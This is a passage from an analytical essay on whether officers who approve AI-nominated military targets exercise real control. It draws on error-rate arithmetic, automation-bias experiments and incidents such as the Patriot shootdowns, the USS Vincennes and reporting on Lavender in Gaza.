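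Even a good reviewer may approve many wrong targets when most nominations are wrong. In the farming district described earlier, the software flagged 9 launchers and 99 ordinary lorries. With *d* = 90% and *f* = 10%, a reviewer would approve about 8 of the launchers and 10 of the lorries, so more than half of the approved targets would be wrong. The arrangement would be a bad one even though her control was far from nominal.

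### Trusting an instrument with a known error rate

A nurse is right to act on a digital thermometer without knowing how its sensor works if the manufacturer has tested it. *Measure what the machine does not what it means*, a reply to Maoz on the forum LessWrong, applies this reasoning to weapons. A naval officer who authorises a Tomahawk missile strike has to know how the missile performs, how it fails and which rules govern its use, but is not expected to understand its guidance algorithm. On this view, AI systems should be "statistically legible", meaning that public testing has established their error rates well enough for an officer to make an informed decision. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) likewise proposes benchmarks to help officers learn a military model's limits and judge its suggestions critically.

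This is a good objection to the idea that trust requires inspection, but the captain's trust can be reasonable while her control over identity is nominal. Suppose reliable local tests show that 98 flags in 100 are right. She would be justified in approving each flag, but if she has nothing else to go on, she will also approve the two wrong ones, so her *d* and *f* are both zero. Her approvals did not keep the error rate low, though the people who tested the software and decided where to use it may have.

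Knowing the error rate does help her, because she can refuse to use the software where it performs badly. In the farming district, she could reject every flag or ask for a different source of intelligence. Premise 2 is therefore too broad if it covers the choice of whether to rely on a system at all, and it has to be limited to telling one nomination from another.

The comparison with a thermometer also assumes that the known rate still applies, and there are at least three ways in which it may not:

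- **Conditions change.** The thermometer works much the same in another ward. The farming-district software became far less reliable when the mix of vehicles changed.
- **Adversaries respond.** A patient's fever does not try to fool the thermometer. An enemy who learns what the software flags can put out decoys or disguise launchers as farm lorries, so an error rate measured before the enemy adapted may be badly wrong afterwards.
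- **Armed forces put systems to untested uses.** Developers may have tested software on desert launchers, and a headquarters may then use it to nominate vehicles in a town. Nobody has measured the error rate for that use.

Errors in war can also take a long time to discover. If a missile burns out the lorry, staff can confirm the hit without ever learning what the lorry was carrying. The brigade might then keep believing an error rate that stopped being accurate weeks ago.

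However, the LessWrong reply points out that human targeting is hard to inspect too, since commanders may receive a few bullet points that summarise hours of confusion. It proposes measuring how often existing human procedures harm civilians and requiring any AI component to do better. That would be a sound way to decide whether to use the software, but it would not show what the captain adds to it.

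### Confidence scores and explanations

The captain's screen also shows a confidence score, which creates a problem for premise 2 if wrong nominations tend to score lower. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 nominations have high scores and 20 of those are wrong, while the other 500 have low scores and 80 are wrong. If the captain rejects every nomination with a low score, she rejects 80 per cent of the wrong ones and about 47 per cent of the right ones. Of the targets she approves, 4 per cent are wrong, compared with 10 per cent of all nominations. Her approval therefore depends to some extent on whether the nomination is correct, even though she has used no evidence from outside the system.

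Strictly speaking, then, premise 2 is false. However, a line of code could apply the same cut-off, and the captain would again approve everything that reached her. A better version of the premise is that a reviewer adds something to the system only if, *among nominations with the same output*, she rejects a larger share of the wrong ones than of the right ones. The score cannot help her do that, so among nominations that all score 0.90, she needs some other reason to doubt one and not another.

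An explanation can provide such a reason, but only if she can use it. Schwarz describes a neural network trained to tell wolves from dogs that classified pictures by their backgrounds, labelling animals on snow as wolves and animals on grass as dogs. A reviewer who learned this would have good reason to distrust the label on a husky in the snow. The explanation helps because she already knows, independently of the network, that snow does not make an animal a wolf.

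Suppose the captain's software explains its label with "Vehicle dimensions and movement history are consistent with a launcher". This restates the label in more detail. Long farm lorries have similar dimensions and also stop in odd places, so she would probably have received the same explanation for any of them. If the explanation were instead "This vehicle left the ammunition store at 06.14", it still wouldn't be independent evidence, but she could look for some by asking whoever was watching the store.

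More explanation can also make review worse. In *Beyond Accuracy*, language-model reviewers rejected more correct work when given more detailed traces of how another system reached its answer. One proposed reason is that a longer trace contains more claims to confirm, and a reviewer may count any claim it cannot confirm as a fault. Human officers may behave differently, but the result is a reason to measure *f* as well as *d* before concluding that an explanation has helped.

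### Reviewing the data that produced the error

The software mistakenly flags only lorries whose images and movements resemble a launcher's, so the ones that reach the captain are not a random sample. If she then reviews the same image, she is looking for a difference that the software did not find in the same data, and this pushes *d* towards *f*.

The reasoning can be made exact. Let *r(s)* be the probability that she rejects a nomination when her screen shows *s*. Her decision depends only on the screen, so:

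- *d* is the sum, over all possible screens, of *r(s)* times the share of wrong nominations that produce screen *s*.
- *f* is the same sum with the share of right nominations.

If wrong and right nominations produce each screen equally often, the two sums are identical, so *d* = *f* for any rule she could follow.

Correct and wrong nominations will usually differ a little. Suppose the only clue is a tarpaulin, which covers 60 per cent of the wrongly flagged vehicles and 50 per cent of the launchers. The captain gets the widest gap between *d* and *f* by rejecting everything under a tarpaulin, which gives *d* = 60% and *f* = 50%. If 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, this lowers the error rate among approved targets only from 10 to about 8 per cent, and she rejects 450 real launchers. Few commanders would tolerate that for long, and she would probably go back to approving nearly everything.

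A person can, however, draw different conclusions from the same picture. The captain might notice a plough beside the lorry that had no effect on the classifier's output. The sanity check that The Cipher Brief described can work this way and keep *d* above *f* for mistakes that are obvious to people. It works less well on a decoy, which an enemy may have built to fool people as well as software.

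Adding reviewers does not solve the problem if they all rely on the same data. Suppose two officers each reject half of the wrong nominations, and either can stop an attack. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they stop 75 per cent. If they make the same mistakes because they see the same misleading images, they stop 50 per cent, no more than one officer would alone. The US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026 shows how an error can get past several human reviewers. According to the LessWrong reply, a preliminary US military investigation concluded that the strike relied on outdated intelligence, and human analysts, lawyers and commanders all approved it. Public satellite imagery would have shown a sports field beside the building. Whatever part software played in the nomination, independent evidence was available, and the reviewers either did not look at it or did not act on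 it.

Two engineers at Tel Aviv University have modelled how much a person contributes to such decisions. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, consider a machine that classifies each object as a target or not, and a person who then decides whether to attack. They write *Y* for the machine's classification and *X* for the person's decision, and define the person's share of responsibility as

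H(X|Y) / H(X)

*H(X)* is the entropy of the decision, which measures how uncertain an observer would be about it in advance. *H(X|Y)* is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the machine's classification. The person's share is 0 if she always follows the machine, because no uncertainty remains, and 1 if her decisions are unrelated to its classifications.

Douer and Meyer then assume that she is rational, knows the machine's error rates and wants the same outcomes as its designers. Her share depends largely on how well she can tell targets from non-targets compared with the machine. When the machine's sensitivity is more than double hers, her share falls below 20 per cent. When it is more than triple, her share is close to zero, because a rational person would nearly always defer to such a machine. When the two are equally matched, her share is between 40 and 60 per cent if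 both are good at the task, and between 60 and 80 per cent if both are poor at it, because a weak machine adds little to her judgment. As long as time is not a factor, her share in this model is the same whether she has to approve each attack or only has the power to stop it.

These figures favor the captain because Douer and Meyer assume that, for a given object, her information is uncorrelated with the machine's, as it might be if she used a camera and it used radio signals. In a later paper they note that if the two sources were perfectly correlated, one would be redundant. They conclude that people make a significant contribution only when they add something, such as independent information or a better ability to choose between actions.

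The formula, however, measures how far the officer determines the attack, which is not control in the sense used here. Whether she makes the attack more accurate has to be tested separately. If she tossed a coin over each target, her share would be 1, because her decisions would be unrelated to the machine's classifications. They would also be unrelated to the truth, so her *d* and *f* would both be 50 per cent and her control would be nominal. The model excludes this case only by assuming that she is rational.

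In a laboratory experiment, Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, gave participants a classification task and machine aids of varying quality. Participants' measured shares of responsibility correlated strongly with those the model predicted, but people who were poor at the task relied too little on a much better machine. A low share can therefore sensibly result from working with a good machine, and a higher one can mean that somebody is overruling it without good reason. Experiments on over-trust show that people also rely on machines too much.

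### Whether approvers lack the means to check

Premise 3 is an empirical claim, and its truth varies by system and headquarters. An analyst with live video of a single building may be well placed to check a nomination, while an officer with twelve nominations in a queue may not be. Schwarz, Maoz and Villar give reasons to expect approvers to miss errors, but they do not report how often approvers catch them.

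The number of reviewers a force needs depends on how long each review takes. The Innovator quotes Mark Montgomery, a retired US admiral, as estimating that the US military was processing "roughly a thousand potential targets a day" and striking most of them. Reviewing 1,000 targets for 10 minutes each would take about 167 hours, which would require about 21 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), critics report 20-second reviews from one recent conflict. At that rate, one reviewer could finish all 1,000 in about 5.6 hours.

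Twenty-one officers is not many for a large armed force, so a shortage of review time is partly a staffing decision. But extra minutes help only if the reviewer has evidence to examine, and the captain with an hour and an empty queue had none. If the evidence she needs has to come from a drone an hour's flight away, even 10 minutes is too short.

Reviewers under pressure may also change how they work. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, predicts that people who delay a fast system will bundle decisions together, defer too much to recommendations or alter the system's settings without permission. If the captain bundles twelve nominations and approves or rejects them with one press, she gives the right and wrong ones the same answer. She can then separate good nominations from bad only when groups differ in their share of good ones.

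Skill is harder to assess. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes the irony of asking people to supervise systems that were introduced because people were not good enough at the task. It also describes the research as mixed and cites cases in which operators detected a machine's errors. Those cases show that human review can work, but they don't contradict premise 3, which claims only that approvers often lack the means to check.

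Authority includes more than permission to press Reject. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), an air traffic controller should be able to accept, modify or override an AI recommendation, ask pilots or supervisors to verify it, switch off an AI function for a time, or refer the problem to technical support. The captain has only two buttons. If she suspects that the software is misclassifying grain lorries as launchers, she can reject this lorry, but she can't ask anyone to look at it from the road or suspend the software until someone has investigated. *Signals in the Noise* adds that review can fail in an institution that rewards speed over verification, which could make even the Reject button hard for her to use.

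Some writers deny that premise 3 describes current practice. Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) calls it a persistent misunderstanding that people have left the loop in the American campaign against Iran, or that they approve strikes in seconds. It maintains that human judgment remains central to targeting. This may be true of some headquarters and false of others. Even where it is true, longer deliberation would not show that approval is more than nominal, because an officer can deliberate at length over misleading data.

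Several of the proposed remedies concern how the reviewer spends her time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's, and give a reason whether they agree or disagree. It also recommends auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. Recording her judgment first would stop the machine's label from influencing how the captain interprets the image, but it would not give her a second source. If the image is all she has, her independent judgment about a lorry under some trees may be a guess.

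An armed force could find out how much its reviewers contribute by estimating *d* and *f*. In an exercise, it could mix known false nominations with known true ones and count how many of each its officers reject. The false ones would have to resemble the software's real mistakes, because officers could catch an obvious error, such as a tractor labelled as a launcher, with very little scrutiny.

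## Automation bias and algorithm aversion: what experiments show

Psychologists and political scientists have run laboratory versions of that exercise. They give people a mix of right and wrong advice, often from a machine, and count how often people follow each kind. The results help test the claim by Schwarz and others that people who work with fast software stop questioning it.

### Two ways to misjudge a machine

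Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants, which lowers *d*, the share of wrong nominations that a reviewer rejects. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is correct, which raises *f*, the share of correct nominations that a reviewer rejects. Writers on military AI often illustrate the two tendencies with the Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 and the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

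*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that automation bias can cause. An error of omission is a failure to act because the machine gave no alert. If the captain's software normally marks occupied buildings but has left the farmhouse unmarked, she may not look for signs that a family lives there. An error of commission is acting on a machine's wrong advice. The captain commits one if she approves the attack on the lorry even though she can see a plough hitched to it.

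Not every wrong approval is a sign of automation bias. A captain who has only the software's label to go on, and good reason to trust it, will approve the software's rare mistakes without being biased. Her control can therefore be nominal whether or not she is biased.

### Why people miss the errors of reliable systems

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the irony of asking people to supervise the automation that replaced them. People are poor at watching a display on which almost nothing goes wrong, and operators who no longer do a task by hand gradually lose the skill they would need to take over.

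In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how people monitor an automated aid in a simulated flight task. Some participants had an aid that was very reliable but not perfect, and others had only the instruments. Participants with the aid missed events that it did not flag. They also followed its recommendations when these contradicted their training and other instruments that were always right.

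One explanation is that checking takes effort, and checks find fewer mistakes as a system improves. Suppose a careful check takes the captain five minutes. If one nomination in 10 is wrong, she will find a mistake about once every 50 minutes. If one in 100 is wrong, finding one will take more than eight hours of checking. After enough checks that find nothing, she may only be glancing at the screen when the wrong nomination arrives. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, fits this explanation. In the research it covered, people made more of these errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

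A better classifier may therefore make its reviewer worse, but the two together can still approve fewer wrong targets. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong and the reviewer catches 60 of them and approves the other 40. The force then buys better software that makes only 10 mistakes in 1,000, and the reviewer becomes so complacent that she catches only one. She now approves nine wrong targets instead of 40, and almost all of that improvement comes from the software.

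### Nine thousand people and ten aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using a set of defined features. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants did ten real ones, in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft with some of its features obscured.

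After giving an answer, participants usually received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change it. Horowitz and Kahn randomised whether the recommendation was right and whether they described the adviser as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still going through it.

People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they could. How often they did so after advice from the AI depended on their background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured with questions about knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted chance of a change was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they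 know.

However, the curve counts people who changed a wrong answer to a right one together with people who did the reverse, so it shows how much people relied on the AI's advice but not whether they relied on it too much. The upper end of the curve is also uncertain because only 25 of the 9,016 participants got full marks on both AI knowledge questions.

### Cadets at West Point

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the nine-country study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets correctly identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft, compared with 52 per cent for the public, which is barely better than guessing.

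Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias by counting the rounds in which a participant changed an answer to match wrong advice from the AI, and algorithm aversion by counting the rounds in which a participant did not follow correct advice. Both counts included only the five easier rounds, in which participants could verify the answer by comparing the aircraft with a guide.

| Measure | Rounds counted | Cadets | Public |
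|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice | All easier rounds with AI advice (516 for cadets, 1,592 for the public) | 3.9% (20 rounds) | 9.0% (143 rounds) |
| Did not follow correct AI advice | The same rounds | 44.4% (229 rounds) | 45.1% (718 rounds) |
| Followed wrong AI advice, adjusted for differences between the groups | Only easier rounds in which the AI's advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

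The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. The 8.3 and 18.2 per cent are better estimates of how often people follow wrong advice when they get it. They are also adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and AI background. By either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

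The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to interpret because the table's total of 516 easier rounds with AI advice seems to include rounds in which the cadet already agreed with the AI. The 236 cadets did 1,180 easier rounds. If they received AI advice in 44 per cent of those, as they did across the whole experiment, they received it in about 519 rounds, almost exactly the table's total. If the total does include rounds of agreement, a cadet who correctly answered "enemy", learned that the AI's answer was also "enemy" and kept the answer may count as having rejected correct advice.

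Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from participants' confidence in their own first answers. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that cadets are as averse to algorithms as the public, or that either group is more prone to algorithm aversion than to automation bias.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing, while it made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a person. Kahn and colleagues count this in the cadets' favour, since testing is a good reason to trust a system. But the experimenters randomised whether the advice was right, so the description of the testing was uninformative, and the cadets had no way of knowing that. An officer who has learned to trust tested systems similarly depends on somebody else having tested hers properly, in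 conditions like the ones she faces.

It is also unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped, but say they cannot prove it. After they accounted for other differences, neither AI background nor trust in AI predicted who would follow wrong advice. Members of the public answered in 2022, three years before the cadets, and chatbots became common in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft does not require knowledge of AI, and that the average person probably still knows little about it.

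The biggest limitation for the captain's case is that the study measures automation bias using only the easier rounds. This is sensible, because following wrong advice is not clearly a bias when people cannot tell that it is wrong. But it means the cadets had what they needed to check the AI. The captain would be in a similar position if she had a clear photograph of the lorry and a chart showing how launchers differ from farm vehicles. The results suggest that cadets usually use such evidence when they have it, but do not show what they would do without it.

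The harder rounds were closer to her situation because one of the three identifying features was completely hidden. In the nine-country study, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer after AI advice in these rounds than in easier ones. The difference is small, but it suggests that people rely more on a machine when they can see less for themselves.

Several other features of the experiment may have made the cadets look better than they would in a headquarters:

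- They gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. This is one of the remedies that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposed for rubber-stamping. The captain sees the software's label first.
- They did only ten rounds, and much of the advice was wrong. They did not have weeks of accurate advice to make them complacent.
- Nobody's life depended on their answers. They earned a bonus of 0.1 per cent of the marks for a course by completing the survey.
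- The experiment could not detect errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers.

The stakes could also work the other way, since cadets might take more care if they believed that a mistake would kill someone.

### Simulated decisions to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested people who were much less able to check the AI's advice. In the first of two experiments, 135 participants played drone operators. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, and a symbol on each image showed whether the place contained enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. They could look at the image for as long as they liked, but without the symbol it did not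 show who was there.

After participants had answered, a humanlike robot gave its opinion. It had introduced itself as able to process images but fallible, and had stressed that the final decision was theirs. It actually agreed or disagreed at random. Participants could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. They seem to have taken the task seriously. They had first seen pictures of civilians, including children, and of the aftermath of a drone strike, according to UC Merced's *Study*, the university's own account of the research.

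When the robot disagreed, participants reversed 58.3 per cent of their identifications and 61.9 per cent of their decisions about whether to kill. Their first identifications were right in 72.1 per cent of trials, but when the robot disagreed, only 53.8 per cent of their final identifications were right. The second experiment, which had 423 participants according to the Houston Herald, used virtual robots that looked more or less human. People trusted the most humanlike version slightly more than the least humanlike one, but they reversed most of their decisions whichever version disagreed.

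These rates make it possible to estimate *d* and *f* for the first experiment, if participants' first answers were equally accurate whether or not the robot then disagreed. That assumption is probably true, because the robot disagreed at random.

| | Wrong advice contradicted (*d*) | Right advice contradicted (*f*) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' first answers | 72% | 28% |
| Their answers after the robot's opinion | about 34% | about 9% |

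The participants' control was not nominal even after they heard the robot, because they still rejected more of its wrong advice than of its right advice. Their memory of the symbols gave them some independent evidence, which continued to affect their answers. But the gap between *d* and *f* shrank from 44 percentage points to about 25, and they would have made fewer mistakes if they had ignored the robot.

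Some of the participants' deference was reasonable given what they knew. The robot seemed competent, and they received no feedback that could have shown them its advice was no better than chance. A person who is right 72 per cent of the time should usually defer to an adviser who is right 90 per cent of the time. Holbrook and colleagues call the result overtrust, which is correct when judged by the robot's actual accuracy. Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to change their minds.

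When the robot agreed with people and they kept their answer, their confidence also rose by 16 per cent on average, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right. An approver who says she is confident in a target may therefore feel that way only because the software identified it first.

Holbrook and colleagues say they did not design the task to model real military procedures. Officers do not normally identify targets by remembering a symbol they saw for less than a second. The experiment is more useful as evidence of how people respond when they have a weak impression of their own and no way to confirm it.

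### What officers say about trusting AI

More senior officers showed signs of caution in a survey that Lushenko conducted at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026). He used a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of a scenario to estimate the effect of each. The officers read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled military technology that differed in features such as its precision, its degree of autonomy and the number of civilians killed. They rated their trust in the technology each time, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

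Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. Trust averaged 0.68 when humans and machines shared control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. It fell to 0.47 in the scenarios with the most civilian deaths. Lushenko argues that these results contradict claims that service members defer uncritically to machines. One officer wrote that a strike system with no human to hold accountable should be more than 95 per cent accurate.

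However, the survey measured what officers say they trust and did not require them to accept or reject a recommendation. The descriptions also told them how precise the system was and how many civilians had died. The captain does not have the civilian death count when she presses Approve, and she may not know the system's precision. Officers who would distrust a system with a poor record could still approve its mistakes if they had not seen that record.

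People can also be wary of autonomous weapons without being wary of software that gives advice. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 members of the public in nine countries. In every country, fully autonomous lethal force had the least support of the six military uses of AI they asked about. The captain's software would not be in that category, because a person approves each attack.

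### Which premises the experiments test

The West Point experiment weakens the claim, sometimes made by critics of the human in the loop, that officers will defer to a machine even when they could catch its errors. It does so at least for trained people who have clear evidence and have already given their own answer. The experiment does not refute the claim, because the cadets never worked with a system that had been right for weeks, and work by Skitka and colleagues suggests that people can ignore good evidence when an aid is very reliable.

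The argument that approval is often nominal does not depend on that claim. Its third premise is that approvers often lack the evidence, time, skill or authority to check nominations. The experiments do not test this premise, because the researchers decided how much the participants could see. To find out how much officers can see, researchers would have to study their work. Before citing the West Point results to defend the captain's approval, a government would have to show that she has something like the cadets' guide.

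The revised second premise is that a reviewer needs some evidence beyond the system's output to tell its right nominations from its wrong ones. The drone experiment is consistent with this, since participants' memories helped them reject more wrong advice than right. It also suggests that independent evidence may not be enough, because people may abandon weak evidence as soon as a machine's advice contradicts it. These experiments could not confirm or refute the first premise, because it is about what counts as control over hitting the right target.

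The same distinction limits what training can do. Better training might make the captain more willing to reject a nomination when she notices a plough, but it cannot help her act on radio intercepts she has never seen. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that the designs that best reduce automation bias encourage people to verify a machine's output independently. Such a design would have to give the captain information she could use to check the nomination.

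Kahn and colleagues also point out that over-reliance can come from orders rather than individual psychology. If standard procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, an officer can over-rely on it without being biased. Testing her in a laboratory would not reveal the problem, because the senior officers who wrote the procedures made the mistake.

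## What is known about human approval in practice

Armed forces rarely let outsiders watch officers approve attacks, so most public evidence about what approvers can see comes from inquiries into attacks that hit the wrong target. These inquiries can show why somebody missed a mistake, but not what share of mistakes approvers catch, because rejecting a bad nomination seldom leads to an inquiry.

### The Patriot and the Tornado

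Late on 22 March 2003, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The Patriot is a ground-based missile system that tracks objects in the air by radar and uses software to classify them as aircraft or as various kinds of missile. British investigators had the wreckage, the flight recorder and statements from witnesses in both forces. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes their findings.

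The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming directly towards them. They had about one minute to decide. They could have held fire, and the software would then probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms.

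The battery's one check was an electronic query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which equipment on a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. It got no reply because the Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not display. The battery could not try a second, unencrypted mode because it did not have the codes loaded.

This check was also less independent than it seems. The software already counted the lack of an IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile. Neither a missile nor a friendly jet with broken IFF equipment would reply, so the silence gave the crew no further reason to believe the label. The other criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was thought to have, and a Tornado descending to land met them.

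The Ministry of Defence said that a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, noted that Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the 30 days of the campaign, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. Friendly flights therefore outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, a more extreme form of the base-rate problem in the farming-district example. The board thought the Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack but not these conditions, and it recommended giving operators more control.

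### A second look that fired a missile

After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted a "second look" before any further launch. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the US Army's efforts to improve Patriot operators' vigilance after the shootdowns, describes what happened next in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

The Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each engagement, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. Commanders left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone returned it to ready.

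On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". He only meant to prepare, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its own seeker, found no ballistic missile, and homed in on a nearby US Navy F-18, killing the pilot.

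The director was in the loop and gave the order that released the missile, but he did not know or did not remember that it would do so. An Army board later recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted because the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do.

US law already required positive human control over such systems. In Hawley's experience, developers and commanders considered the requirement met if there was "a warm body at the system's control station". He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, so he is not a neutral witness, but the British findings on training support his view.

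Two of the Patriot system's 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft. The other nine were against real missiles, and the Defense Science Board counted eight of those as successes and the ninth as a probable success. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, quote a reporter who was with Patriot units and saw displays that showed missiles where none existed and labelled friendly aircraft as missiles. Since Patriots shot down only two aircraft, crews presumably helped by holding fire on some of the other false tracks. Nobody has published how many, so it is impossible to calculate *d*, the share of wrong nominations that crews rejected.

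After the second shootdown, the Air Force took over approval of Patriot launches. This gave the decision to people with a wider view of the airspace, but Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for anyone to ask them. Patriot units launched no more interceptors in that campaign, and luckily they faced no more ballistic missiles.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. Some writers cite the case as an example of too much trust in Aegis, the ship's computerised combat system, while others cite it as an example of people ignoring correct information from the system.

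The US Department of Defense's official inquiry, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), fits the second reading better. As Bode and Watts recount its findings, Aegis showed the airliner climbing, but the crew told the captain, Will Rogers, that it was descending. Senior staff, including the officer in charge of air defence, did not check the display. Aegis could not identify aircraft types, so the label "F-14" was the crew's own interpretation. The investigators found little fault with the system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*.

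However, the way Aegis presented its data may have contributed to the mistake. It first assigned the airliner track number 4474, then automatically changed it to 4131. The old number went to a US Navy A-6 landing on an aircraft carrier, and Rogers did not know about the change. Bode and Watts think this probably led to the false report of a descent. If a crew member looked up 4474, the computer would presumably have given correct figures for the A-6, which was descending. The crew would then have trusted accurate data about the wrong aircraft, which is neither automation bias nor algorithm aversion in the usual sense.

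Rogers had about four minutes between the airliner's appearance on radar at 10:47 and his decision at 10:51, while his ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. The Navy had loosened its rules on opening fire after an Iraqi jet killed 37 sailors on the USS Stark the year before. The crew took the airliner's failure to answer the ship's warnings as a sign of hostility, though its pilot was probably not listening on those channels. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* quotes Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wrote that in the time available Rogers could hardly protect his ship and also clear up every ambiguity.

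Rogers could have chosen not to fire. The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, received the same radar data over a link between the ships but did not fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter. He may have been under less pressure, since the Vincennes and another frigate were fighting the gunboats and the Sides was not. Specialists on the Sides identified the airliner's civilian transponder code at almost the moment the Vincennes launched its missiles.

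The approval was therefore substantive but wrong. Rogers weighed several pieces of evidence, and an accurate report of the airliner's altitude might have changed his mind. The evidence for this is good but imperfect. The inquiry had the ship's recorded data, but the US military was investigating itself, and people still dispute some details.

### What Bode and Watts found

Bode and Watts, two scholars of international relations, studied these incidents and other airliner shootdowns, and catalogued 28 air-defence systems. They conclude that decades of automation have left operators with a role that is "minimal but at the same time impossibly complex". Operators normally watch the software run. When something unusual happens, they have to decide within seconds whether to overrule a process that they have not been following closely and may not understand.

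Several of the short-range systems in their catalogue can go from detecting a target to engaging it in about six seconds in automatic mode. The Iranian crew that shot down a Ukrainian airliner over Tehran in January 2020 had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data. According to Iranian officials, the operator tried to get authorisation from his superiors but could not get through. Bode and Watts list three things that an operator needs for meaningful control:

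- a working understanding of how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses
- enough understanding of the situation
- the capacity to scrutinise what the system recommends

Bode and Watts argue that operators often lack all three, which makes their decisions meaningless in practice, and that states have come to accept this without saying so. The incidents support the claim that operators can lack all three, but they are weaker evidence that this happens often, because Bode and Watts chose incidents in which something had gone badly wrong. A study of routine engagements and near misses might give a different picture, but armed forces have not published the material for one.

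Horowitz and Scharre counted supervised air defences as under meaningful human control, and tested their definition of such control against these systems. Bode and Watts think this reasoning lets existing practice lower the standard. An operator has no time to deliberate about a single target in a six-second engagement, so anyone who calls the engagement controlled must mean that people exercised control earlier, when they decided where and when to switch on automatic mode.

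Some designs do give the operator better evidence. Bode and Watts quote the French manufacturer Thales on an infrared camera it added to its Crotale system. The radar shows only that something is flying, while the camera can show whether it is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone. Thales is promoting its own product, but the camera is the kind of separate source that the Patriot crew lacked.

### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

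The most widely quoted claims about rapid approval come from the war in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on Lavender, a system that he said rated Gaza's residents by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that the army had approved its use after a check of several hundred cases found it right about 90 per cent of the time. One officer said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and that the main check was whether the target was male.

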